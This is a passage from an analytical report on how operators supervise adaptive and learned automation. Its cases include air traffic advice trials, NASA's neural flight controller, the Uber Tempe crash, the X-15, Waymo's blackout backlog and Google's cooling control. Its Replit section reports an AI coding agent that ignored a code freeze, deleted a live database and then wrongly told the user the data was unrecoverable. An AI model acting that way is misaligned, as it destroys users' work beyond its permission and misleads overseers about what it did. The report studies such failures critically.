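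More surprisingly, controllers rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions, possibly because they distrusted advice from a machine. Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested this explanation with five experienced Swedish controllers, who received advice labelled as coming either from automation or from a colleague. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 proposals, so acceptance could hardly differ between the two labels. In questionnaires, they rated the supposedly human advice as somewhat safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same under both labels.

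Westin, Borst and Hilburn report in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* that some participants also accepted advice they disagreed with. One explained that there had been no reason to distrust it. A manager therefore can't tell from a log of accepted advice what the operators would have done themselves, or whether they expected the advice.

The same paper reports a trial with nine trainees, who accepted 14 of 18 matching proposals and 12 of 18 non-matching ones. As at Shannon, they accepted more of the matching proposals, but the difference was two proposals and could easily be due to chance.

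### How consistent controllers are with themselves

Another possible reason for the rejections is that the controllers had changed their minds. Westin reexamined the first phase at Shannon, in which each controller had unknowingly solved the same conflict four times. He counted a controller as consistent if at least three of the four solutions matched.

How consistent controllers appear depends on how much of a solution has to match. In one scenario, 15 of the 16 controllers consistently sent the same aircraft through first. In another, only one controller was consistent when the comparison included which aircraft to move, whether to change its heading or speed, and in which direction. Westin concludes that controllers are consistent in their broad decisions but not in the details, and that they often disagree with one another.

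Even the first half of that conclusion needs care, because three matches out of four is an easy test to pass. Suppose a controller tosses a coin each time to decide which of two aircraft goes first. The chance of getting the same answer at least three times is

$$\frac{1+4+4+1}{16} = 62.5\%.$$

In one of the four scenarios, only 7 of the 16 controllers (44%) passed on this measure, which is no better than the coin. The scenario in which 15 passed has a different explanation. There, 92.2% of all the solutions sent the same aircraft first. If every controller had made that choice with the same probability each time, the share passing would have been about

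$$0.922^4 + 4 \times 0.922^3 \times 0.078 \approx 97\%.$$

The controllers repeated their own choices on that conflict because nearly all of them made the same choice. These figures do not show a personal style, which would make controllers more consistent than the group's preference explains.

The Swedish trials had a similar result. Of 14 controllers and trainees, seven usually sent the aircraft they moved behind the other one, four usually sent it in front, and three did each twice. If all 14 had chosen at random, about five would have split evenly. Westin and colleagues found that all 14 were consistent by at least one of four definitions, but with four definitions, each person had several chances to qualify.

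People also described their own habits poorly. In the Swedish conflict between aircraft A and B, seven participants consistently had A pass behind B. When the researchers asked how they would prefer to solve it, none of them chose that solution, and four chose the opposite. Engineers who used interviews to build a "matching" assistant could therefore end up with one that doesn't match how operators actually solve conflicts.

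This limits how much matching helps a supervisor predict the system. Assuming that the system will do what they would do works for choices the supervisor makes the same way every time. If the supervisor turns an aircraft by 20 degrees one day and 35 another, they can't predict the angle this way, even if the machine is an exact copy of them. None of these trials tested predictability directly by asking controllers to predict the advice before they saw it.

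Averaging may also have led controllers to reject replays of their own solutions. Westin and colleagues later wrote that the "own" solutions at Shannon were a mixture of exact copies and averages of a controller's repeated solutions. An average of two solutions may be one that the controller would never have chosen.

### A neural network in the flight controls

A pilot has less time than a controller to judge what a machine is doing, because the machine acts many times a second through the same controls the pilot uses. NASA tested this situation in its Intelligent Flight Control System project, in which a neural network was meant to keep the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter, flying normally after part of the tail had jammed.

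*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes a neural network added to a conventional flight computer. The computer contains a reference model, which specifies how a well-behaved aircraft should respond to the stick. The computer calculates the control surface movements that should produce this response, then corrects the remaining error. If a surface jams, the error becomes too large for the ordinary correction, and the network adds a further correction.

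The network was simple by modern standards. It multiplied each of its inputs by a weight and added up the results, with 6 weights for roll, 7 for pitch and 10 for yaw. It adjusted those weights in flight, 80 times a second, by the rule

$$\dot W = -G\,\bigl(U_{err}B_a + L\,|U_{err}|\,W\bigr).$$

Here $W$ stands for the weights, $B_a$ for the inputs, $U_{err}$ for the size of the ordinary error correction, and $G$ for the speed of learning. The first term changes a weight whenever its input and the error occur together. The second term pulls the weights back towards zero, with a strength set by $L$, to stop them growing without limit.

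The rule for updating the weights is deterministic, but the weights depend on their history, including the pilot's stick inputs, so the aircraft can handle differently on two flights with the same failure.

The engineers added three protections. A dead zone stopped the network from learning from errors smaller than 120% of those that a healthy aircraft produced during fairly aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator. Each weight had a fixed limit. The network ran on a separate research processor, and the flight-critical processor contained limits and safety monitors.

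In early 2006 two test pilots flew close formation behind another aircraft while the computer held the left stabilator still. Stabilators are moving horizontal tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. With one frozen, pulling the stick back produced half the expected pitching force and made the aircraft roll faster than it pitched.

The pilots rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Pilot A gave the healthy aircraft a 2 for moving into position and a 2 for holding it. Pilot B gave it a 3 and a 2. The table gives their ratings for holding a precise position after the failure. Trim is the position of the surface in steady flight.

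| Frozen position | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At trim | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2° from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4° from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Pilot A noticed a clear benefit in one case, 2° from trim, and said the aircraft felt less sluggish and more like the undamaged one. Consistent with this, measurements showed that the network had cut the unwanted roll by about 30%. Pilot B had the same failure but experienced a pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's response and keep the aircraft swinging.

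Without the network, the aircraft responded almost identically in all three frozen positions for small manoeuvres. Yet pilot B encountered the oscillation in only two of them. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes concluded that the system's behaviour "was not always consistent."

They traced the trouble by putting the weights recorded in flight into a mathematical model of the aircraft and changing them one at a time. The main cause was a pitch weight that had grown large as the controller learned to cancel unwanted pitching. This weight also distorted the roll response. In the third case, a larger roll weight had offset the distortion. In the other two, the roll weight had hardly changed, because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even while the aircraft was oscillating.

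The dead zone was meant to prevent unnecessary learning, but it also blocked the learning that would have fixed the problem. Making it smaller would help in this case but would leave the network more sensitive to ordinary errors. One pitch weight also reached its protective limit in most of the flights, and the pitch response might have improved further if the weight could have kept growing.

This diagnosis was possible because the network had only 23 weights, so engineers could ask what each one did. They could not examine a network with millions of weights one at a time.

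### When the pilot adapts as well

With the network off, Pilot A rated the first failure 5 on one day and 3 on another. On the first attempt, the pilot called the aircraft "real unpredictable in pitch." The failure was the same on the second attempt, but the pilot had practised with frozen stabilators before then. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes had expected the failures to leave the network plenty of room to improve the aircraft's handling, and found the later ratings "disappointingly benign."

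The pilots had also unconsciously learned to move the stick diagonally, which cancelled some of the roll that the failure caused. The network learns by associating errors with inputs. Diagonal movement makes pitch and roll inputs rise and fall together, which makes it harder to assign an error to one of them and may have caused the network to assign some errors to the wrong input.

*Adaptive Controller Effects on Pilot Behavior*, a NASA research abstract, describes the pilot and the software as two adaptive controllers that interact. The experiment varied how long the software took to adapt after a control surface failed. When adaptation took longer, pitch and roll errors were larger and pilots moved the stick more. The abstract recommends that the software adapt as fast as possible, so that the pilot has less time to start compensating for aircraft behavior that is about to change again.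 Trujillo and Gregory likewise found that pilots flew more accurately and with less workload when the controller adapted in three seconds.

Trujillo and Gregory also tried displays that showed how much of the safe flight envelope a manoeuvre was using. Altitude errors and mental demand rose with these displays, although the pilots may have become more aware of the aircraft's condition.

Fast learning can be dangerous, as the second version of the NF-15B network shows. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, explains that one of the first network's inputs included the ordinary error correction, which was also part of its learning signal. The input and the learning signal almost always had the same sign, so their product kept pushing the weight in one direction. Adaptive controllers can drift into instability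 this way. A delay of 50 to 63 milliseconds between the network and the flight computer made the problem worse. Errors persisted after each stick movement, the weight grew, and the aircraft began to oscillate, which produced more error for the network to learn from.

The revised network dropped that input. It had a single, smaller dead zone for each axis, let unneeded weights decay, and learned more slowly during violent manoeuvres. So the advice to adapt as fast as possible holds only while the errors reflect the failure rather than the pilot's latest movement.

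With the stabilator frozen at trim, the largest roll-rate error in a banking manoeuvre was about 14 degrees per second without a network, about the same or worse with the first network, and 7 with the revised one. The average pilot rating for precise formation flying, where lower is better, was 4 without a network, 5 with the first and 3 with the revised one.

The improvement in tracking is more convincing than the improvement in ratings. The earlier report lists ratings of 5, 3 and 4 for this failure without a network. They average 4, but the 5 came from pilot A's first, unpractised attempt. Excluding it lowers the average to 3.5 and the revised network's advantage to half a point. Burken and colleagues say that a definitive rating would need more data.

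In another test, engineers made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards, the small wings near the front, responded. The network clearly helped, and a pilot remarked, "It seems to be much more predictable with the neural networks on." A component that keeps changing can thus make the whole aircraft easier to predict if it restores the response the pilot expects. The NF-15B network was meant to achieve this kind of conformance by copying the behaviour of a familiar aircraft, not the pilot's decisions.

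### Machine-learning agents in the X-62A

Learned agents have flown the X-62A themselves, whereas the NF-15B's network adjusted a pilot's commands. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experimental flight software. DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced in April 2024 that its Air Combat Evolution programme had made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. In September 2023, an agent flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.

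Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout, ready to switch the agent off if it flew dangerously or broke the training rules. DARPA said they never had to do so during the dogfights. This result concerns safety and doesn't show whether the pilots could predict what the agent would do. They may have left it in control because its next move was easy to foresee, or because every move so far had stayed within the rules.

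The agents also changed over the 21 flights, as the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. An engineer therefore can't treat the flights as 21 tests of the same agent, and a safety pilot could not assume that an impression from one flight applied to the next. Bansal and colleagues found the same problem with updates, but at a much lower speed.

The programme also studied trust, equipping an L-29 jet trainer to record pilots' physiological responses as a possible sign of it. After flying as a passenger in the X-62A in May 2024, the US Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, told the Associated Press that he would trust the technology to decide whether to launch weapons. One ride can show a passenger that an agent flies well, but it gives them little basis for knowing where the agent would fail.

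### Matching advice or better advice

The Shannon result supports the popular view that professionals mainly need a system that solves problems as they would. This view is appealing because advice that matches an operator's own solution takes less time to check, and operators who reject everything unfamiliar will get no benefit from a better system.

Advice that perfectly matches a controller's own solution does not change the outcome. Suppose the controller's usual solution adds 10 nautical miles to a flight and the best safe solution adds 7. An assistant that always proposes the usual solution saves no distance, even if the controller accepts it every time. Proposing the best one saves 3 miles whenever the controller accepts it, or an average of 1.7 miles per conflict at the 56.6% acceptance rate of the colleagues' solutions. Matching advice can still save effort and time, but a higher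 acceptance rate does not by itself make it more useful.

The 56.6% may also be the wrong figure for this purpose. The colleagues' solutions at Shannon were different but not better, so controllers lost nothing by refusing them. The figure does not measure how professionals respond to advice that is both unfamiliar and better than their own.

The European project MAHALO tested a working machine-learning system with controllers. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues report trials in two countries with 35 operational controllers, while Linköping University puts the number at 36. According to the university, the trials compared solutions matched to the individual controller, solutions matched to the group, and optimised solutions. They also varied how much of its reasoning the system showed. The individually matched solutions came from conventional data analysis, and the optimised ones came from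 reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error).

CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* reports that the controllers were open to using the system but less keen to accept every proposal or to act on its output without inspecting it first. Such caution is sensible with a learned component, but the assistant saves no time if inspecting a proposal takes as long as solving the problem. At Shannon, controllers needed about five seconds to judge a proposal in a simplified scenario with one planned conflict.

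Matching also has a drawback when several people share a job. When one controller hands traffic over to another at the end of a shift, the second has to understand what the first was doing and why. Westin and colleagues warn that personalised automation may make this harder. If an assistant adapts to each user, the same traffic can produce different advice after a handover, which looks like run-to-run variation to a supervisor responsible for the whole room.

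*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) sets out a design from RTE, which runs the French transmission grid. RTE's operators reroute power by switching lines, and can also change some production or use batteries. They choose an action mainly from experience, then test it in a simulation before carrying it out. As wind and solar power make flows more variable, actions that used to work may fail. Operators can need months to learn an unfamiliar grid.

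Marot and colleagues support both sides of the dispute. They say existing data-driven tools gain less acceptance because these tools ignore operators' experience and preferred way of thinking. But they also want operators to use at least twice as much of the grid's flexibility as they do now, more often and in more varied ways, and an assistant that only copied past decisions could not achieve that.

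The grid operators that Marot and colleagues describe habitually simulate an action before taking it, so they could check that a proposed switch keeps every line within its limits even when the proposal is unfamiliar. The check covers only what the simulation represents, and operators need time to run it before the action is due. It also doesn't prevent over-reliance or the gradual loss of operators' own expertise, the two harms that Marot and colleagues fear most from persuasive recommendations. They recommend regular training and manual problem-solving to counter both. Their paper is a design proposal, so it provides no evidence of how operators would respond. AI4REALNET, a European project that began in 2023, is developing assistants of this kind for electricity grids, railways and air traffic.

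Westin and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis, a compromise for air traffic control in which a new assistant would start by matching the operator's solutions, then move gradually towards better ones as trust grew. This might well raise acceptance, but it would also deliberately introduce drift. An operator who had learned to expect familiar solutions would see them less and less often, with no obvious moment at which to revise that expectation. Announcing each change would give the operator that moment, but it might also reduce the acceptance gained from the early matching.

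## Accident and incident investigations

In the air traffic trials, the researchers made sure that all the advice was safe. Accident investigators study cases where a system was badly wrong and someone was harmed. From logs, video and interviews, they can often reconstruct the causal sequence to fractions of a second and show how a problem at one level of a control chain affected the next. But because they start from the harm, they seldom learn how often the same behaviour ended harmlessly. They also cannot repeat the event with a more predictable component in place, except in simulations, which are only as reliable as their assumptions.

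### Tempe, 2018: a label that kept changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the vehicle, a Volvo SUV, with its own experimental driving system, and one operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did.

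The system detected objects by radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted its path from the usual goal of that kind of object and from its tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already detected it. The system usually assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along the lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, so it predicted that the object would stay where it was.

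Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions and had to start collecting positions again. A single position contains no information about speed. If an object is 5.6 metres from the car's lane and two readings show it approaching at 1.4 metres per second, it will reach the lane in four seconds at that speed.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path or action |
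|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
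| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering around it is no longer possible, and the system suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends, an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator starts to steer |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. A good prediction of her path required a consistent label, but a steadier classifier would not necessarily have saved her, because the prediction also depended on which label it settled on. A steady "pedestrian" label might have worked, because the software could predict a crossing from the observed speed of someone it kept recognising as a pedestrian. With a steady "other" label, it would have predicted that she would stand still. The "vehicle" and "bicycle" labels each lasted long enough for the software to use some history, and both times it predicted that she would travel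 along the left lane.

The car did not brake hard when the system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration above 7 m/s², or deceleration that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to act. Uber added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. If the system could still avoid the crash after that second, it would brake up to its limits. If it could not, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, because the design did not allow hard braking just to make an impact less severe.

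Removing the delay alone would probably not have been enough. Braking that builds at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, so a rough calculation puts the impact speed at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. The limits on braking mattered more. Volvo simulated how the SUV's factory emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. It would have started only 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the simulations, the car still slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. More than four seconds of warning were lost because the system kept changing its label for the woman, and most of the remaining time was lost because of Uber's written rules.

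### What the operator knew

The operator was looking down from about six seconds before the crash until one second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records showed no interaction.

The tablet showed the route and the car's movement. The system did not alert the operator when it began to suppress braking, and the alert that eventually sounded came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to act on. Uber also expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not merely because the software had mislabelled something. An attentive operator would therefore have had to work out from the road alone that the car was not going to stop.

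NTSB investigators estimated that she would still have had two to four seconds to start a response that prevented the crash. That leaves little time for an operator who sees a pedestrian to wait and find out whether the car will slow down. Uber's operators said they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks while the automation was driving, so waiting may have been a natural habit. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

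The board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and called it a typical effect of complacency, which Parasuraman and colleagues had measured in the laboratory. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The factory braking system was off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Uber and Volvo fixed both problems after the crash.

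An attentive operator or working backup braking would thus probably have prevented the death without any change to the classifier. Changes to Uber's software could also have been enough. When Uber simulated the crash with its software of September 2018, the system recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. By then, Uber's engineers had made several changes, including making the system keep its tracking history and allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, so the simulation can't show how much the discarded history alone contributed. Uber and Volvo were also testing their own products, and Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, gave Volvo's result some independent support when it replicated the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy. Volvo's factory system either avoided the dummy or greatly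 reduced the car's speed.

Uber's test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash. That figure does not show how often the software had switched labels in the same way for a person without a collision, because the car missed the person or an operator braked.

### X-15 flight 3-65, 1967: a gain that stayed too high

The X-15 was a rocket plane that a bomber carried aloft and released. The third of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which used an adjustment rule written by engineers and was not a trained network. The only data it could learn from was the motion of the aircraft it was flying.

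The controller steadied the aircraft by measuring how fast it was rotating and moving the controls to oppose the rotation. Its gain set the strength of this response. The right gain varied enormously during a flight because a tail surface that has almost no effect in the thin air at the top of the climb becomes powerful in the dense air lower down. The MH-96 received no measurement of air density, so it raised the gain until the controls began to show a small, rapid oscillation, then backed off. This steadied the aircraft as strongly as possible, but it also kept the loop close to the limit at which, as in the simple gain model, corrections begin to make the error grow. On the way down, the controller had to reduce its gain quickly as the surfaces regained their effect.

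On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment interfered with the controls during the climb. Near the top, the aircraft's nose drifted away from the direction of flight. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, had a needle on his main display that could show either roll or sideslip, depending on a switch. He apparently read it as sideslip when it was showing roll, and his corrections turned the aircraft further off course. The accident board also suspected vertigo. Adams had therefore lost track of the aircraft's attitude before the controller's final failure. His misreading of the needle resembles a mode error.

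According to NASA's *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, the aircraft went out of control at 230,000 feet and close to Mach 5. It spun, then came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, upside down and diving. Recovery was still possible in principle, but the pitch controls started to oscillate. The controller was commanding movements faster than the tail surfaces could make, and this saturation kept it from lowering its gain as the air thickened. The swings grew and the accelerations incapacitated the pilot, Adams. The aircraft broke up and he was killed.

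The adaptation rule used the size of an oscillation as a sign of how much gain the aircraft could tolerate. This works only while the control surfaces can follow the commands, and the rule had no way of representing when they could not. A pilot had no more insight, because the response to a given stick movement depended on a gain that had been changing since launch, and nobody could practise the situation in which the rule failed.

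In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the aircraft's anomalous behaviour with a detailed model of the MH-96 and a full nonlinear model of the X-15's motion. They then designed a replacement controller using stable adaptive control theory developed since the crash. Their 2010 reanalysis, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, also compared the two controllers, and in simulation the modern one kept the aircraft stable where the MH-96 did not.

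This simulation is unusually good evidence by the standards of accident investigation, because it tests a different controller in the same circumstances. The replacement also adapts, which supports the view that the problem was the lack of a stability guarantee rather than adaptation itself. The simulation can't show whether Adams would have kept his heading with a clearer needle. The aircraft's history can't settle this either, because the third X-15 was the only one with the adaptive controller and the only one with the advanced displays. It had made 64 flights before this one, and the programme counted the controller a success overall, so the accident is weak evidence of how often such controllers fail.

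### San Francisco, 2025: a surge of requests upward

In Tempe and on the X-15, a machine did something its supervisor did not foresee, and in San Francisco the unexpected response was a large number of questions.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first sends a request to a remote human assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits at the junction for the answer. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a concentrated spike in requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

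In a later filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses the taxi service, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Requests began to run well above the usual volume at about 5 pm, and the company suspended the service at about 5:55. Some of the stopped cars were stuck in traffic rather than at dark signals, so dividing 1,593 by 7,000 would not give a failure rate.

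A toy model shows why such a backlog can appear suddenly. Suppose a fleet has $N = 800$ cars, the assistants can answer $c = 40$ requests a minute, and each moving car sends a request every $\tau$ minutes on average. A car that is waiting sends no further requests. Once the assistants are fully occupied, the number of cars standing still settles at

$$W = N - c\tau.$$

On an ordinary day, each car makes one request every 40 minutes, the assistants are busy about half the time, and nobody waits long. The assistants can barely keep up at one request every 20 minutes. At one every 16 minutes, 160 cars are standing still and each waits about four minutes. Doubling that rate to one every 8 minutes triples the number of stationary cars to 480, and each waits about 12 minutes.

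Staffing for average demand works as long as the cars need help for unrelated reasons, because their requests are then spread out over time. The power cut caused hundreds of cars to need help at once for the same reason, though any single request would have looked sensible to the assistant who received it. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution during its early deployment and was adapting them to its current scale.

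Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) pointed out that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if remote assistance treats each car as independent. An assistant might have to release one particular car before any of those behind it could move. At a city hearing described by the county transportation authority (SFCTA), Waymo apologised and said that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency services.

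The city's account is harsher than the company's. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on it, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building.

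The two accounts also differ on when the trouble began and ended. Waymo said that its cars had no notable difficulty with dark signals in the first hours. But the first fire crew to reach the substation where the power cut started, at 2:20 pm, had to spend time moving a Waymo car that was blocking traffic. The car may have stopped for some other reason, so this does not directly contradict the company. The city received most reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, which suggests that stopping new rides did little for the cars already stranded. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, while the city had records of at least four such incidents. SFMTA cautioned that its staff kept these records to run emergency services, not to measure the effect of driverless cars, which was hard to separate from the effect of the power cut.

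Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. He seems right about where the backlog arose, but the threshold for requesting help is part of that software, and it determined how much work reached the people.

None of the main regulatory decisions that followed included a finding on the cause. In August 2026, CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an expansion of the service. The agency's staff had asked Waymo about its procedures during disruptions, but ruled that a protest citing the power cut was outside the scope of their review. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) summarises new rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles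 issued in April. Since July, companies have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. They must also report every "immobilization", but the term covers only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive away. In more than 96% of the long stops in San Francisco, the cars eventually drove on, so those stops would not count and a regulator relying on these reports could miss almost all of a similar backlog.

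Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars ask the assistants less often. Marking a region reduces the assistants' load by removing some of their checks. As a result, a Waymo car may now cross a dark junction where it would have stopped before, and drivers and police officers can learn this only by watching the car.

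### Replit, 2025: an agent deletes a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. The agent wrote the software and ran commands, and Lemkin supervised it by typing instructions. He reported on the social network X that on the ninth day the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission.

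When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results. It also told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. Lemkin had complained that the agent ignored a direct order and then misinformed him, but Masad attributed the deletion to the agent's having access to the live database during development work and lacking the right internal documentation. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code. He also pointed out that backups had existed all along.

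Masad's version is more useful to an engineer. A code freeze typed into a conversation only adds text to the model's input, which makes some actions less likely without ruling any out. Separate databases act as an operating envelope that stays in force whatever the model produces. But the separation would not have addressed Lemkin's second complaint. His only feedback about the state of the system came from the component that had just damaged it, and if he had believed the message about recovery, he might have given up on data that was still there.

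The agent's explanation that it panicked is not evidence of the cause, because the agent generated it after the event, like any other output, and neither man offered a log that tied it to the command. Neither described a replay, so nobody can tell whether Lemkin met a common failure or a rare one. Running the agent many times from the same conversation, on a copy of the database, would have shown how often it deleted the data.

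### Which kinds of variation were involved

The Replit agent was probably the only one of these systems that was non-deterministic in the strict sense, because language models usually generate text by random sampling. But nobody showed that the deletion depended on chance. Lemkin would have seen the same thing if the agent always deleted the database from that state.

| Case | Non-determinism in the strict sense | Better-supported descriptions |
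|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Not tested | Sensitivity: the label changed as the view of the same person changed, and discarding the history magnified each change |
| X-15 | Not needed to explain the crash | Adaptation: the response depended on a gain that the controller had adjusted earlier in the flight |
| San Francisco | Not tested | A shared trigger: many cars met the same uncertainty at once and overloaded the people above them |
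| Replit | Likely, but its role is unknown | Opacity: the agent's account of its own action was unreliable |

Opacity also affected the supervisors in the other cases. The Tempe operator's tablet did not show that the label was changing, and the city's dispatchers could not see why a car had stopped or when it would move. Better displays could have reduced both problems without making the software more repeatable.

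A fifth case is more closely related to the numerical causes of non-determinism. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test vehicle hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, concluded that a diagnostic function could mistake a harmless rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's position, according to the California State Assembly paper. The driving system shut itself down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Rounding can differ from run to run, but a fixed program can also make the same rounding error every time. To find out which happened here, an engineer would have to replay the recorded inputs on the same software and hardware. The same test would be needed to determine whether the output of the classifier in Tempe varied between runs.

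## Records of learned controllers in plants and data centres

Unlike accident reports, most published records of learned controllers describe successes. The vendor or plant owner decides whether to publish, and has little reason to announce a failed trial. Even successes often stay private. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, report that the few data-centre companies with experience of specialised AI rarely share their results, for fear of losing a competitive advantage. Published records can show that a learned controller can run a plant under supervision, and how its owners arranged this, but not how often such attempts succeed.

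### From advice to direct control at Google

Google first used machine learning to advise the staff who ran its cooling. Its data-centre chief, Joe Kava, told Data Center Knowledge at that stage, "I still want our engineers to review the recommendations." Google (2016) reported that the recommendations cut cooling energy by 40% in a live test. Before making a recommendation, the system predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that the new settings would stay within operating limits.

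Two years later, Google let the system control the cooling directly at several data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, say the change was made because operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Direct control spared them that work, but it also meant that a person no longer looked at each action before it happened.

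The system repeats the same cycle every five minutes:

1. It takes a snapshot of the cooling equipment from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use.
3. The software discards actions in which it has low confidence, along with any that would break safety limits set by the operators.
4. It sends the best remaining action from the cloud to the data centre.
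5. The local control system checks the action against its own limits, then carries it out.

The last check matters most for safety because it doesn't rely on the neural networks. Even if their assessment of an action is badly wrong, the local system can still reject it. Operators can also leave AI control at any time, and the site's conventional rules then take over. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the system automatically falls back to a neutral state. Google made these transfers gradual to prevent sudden changes.

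Gamble and Gao report that the energy needed per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level when direct control began, and about 30% below it nine months later. Google confined the system to a narrow range of settings, giving up some savings for safety. A comparison with the past can't fully separate the controller's effect from other changes at the sites, such as different weather or newer equipment.

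The improvement also means that the controller's behaviour changed over those nine months. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, said, "Rules don't get better over time, but AI does." Such changes can also make an operator's knowledge of the controller out of date.

Fuenffinger was amazed that the system had learned to use winter conditions to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. During a tornado watch in the Midwest, the system chose settings that the operators found counterintuitive. On closer scrutiny, the settings were right for saving energy in those circumstances, according to Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018).

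Both were automation surprises that ended well, which is probably why people told the stories. A harmful setting might have looked just as strange at first. After seeing several odd decisions turn out to be right, operators have less reason to treat the next one as a warning.

It is unclear how much control the system has today. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports that Google's staff review and implement recommendations, which conflicts with the 2018 account. Practice may differ between sites, or the magazine may be describing the earlier stage.

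### A controlled comparison in two commercial buildings

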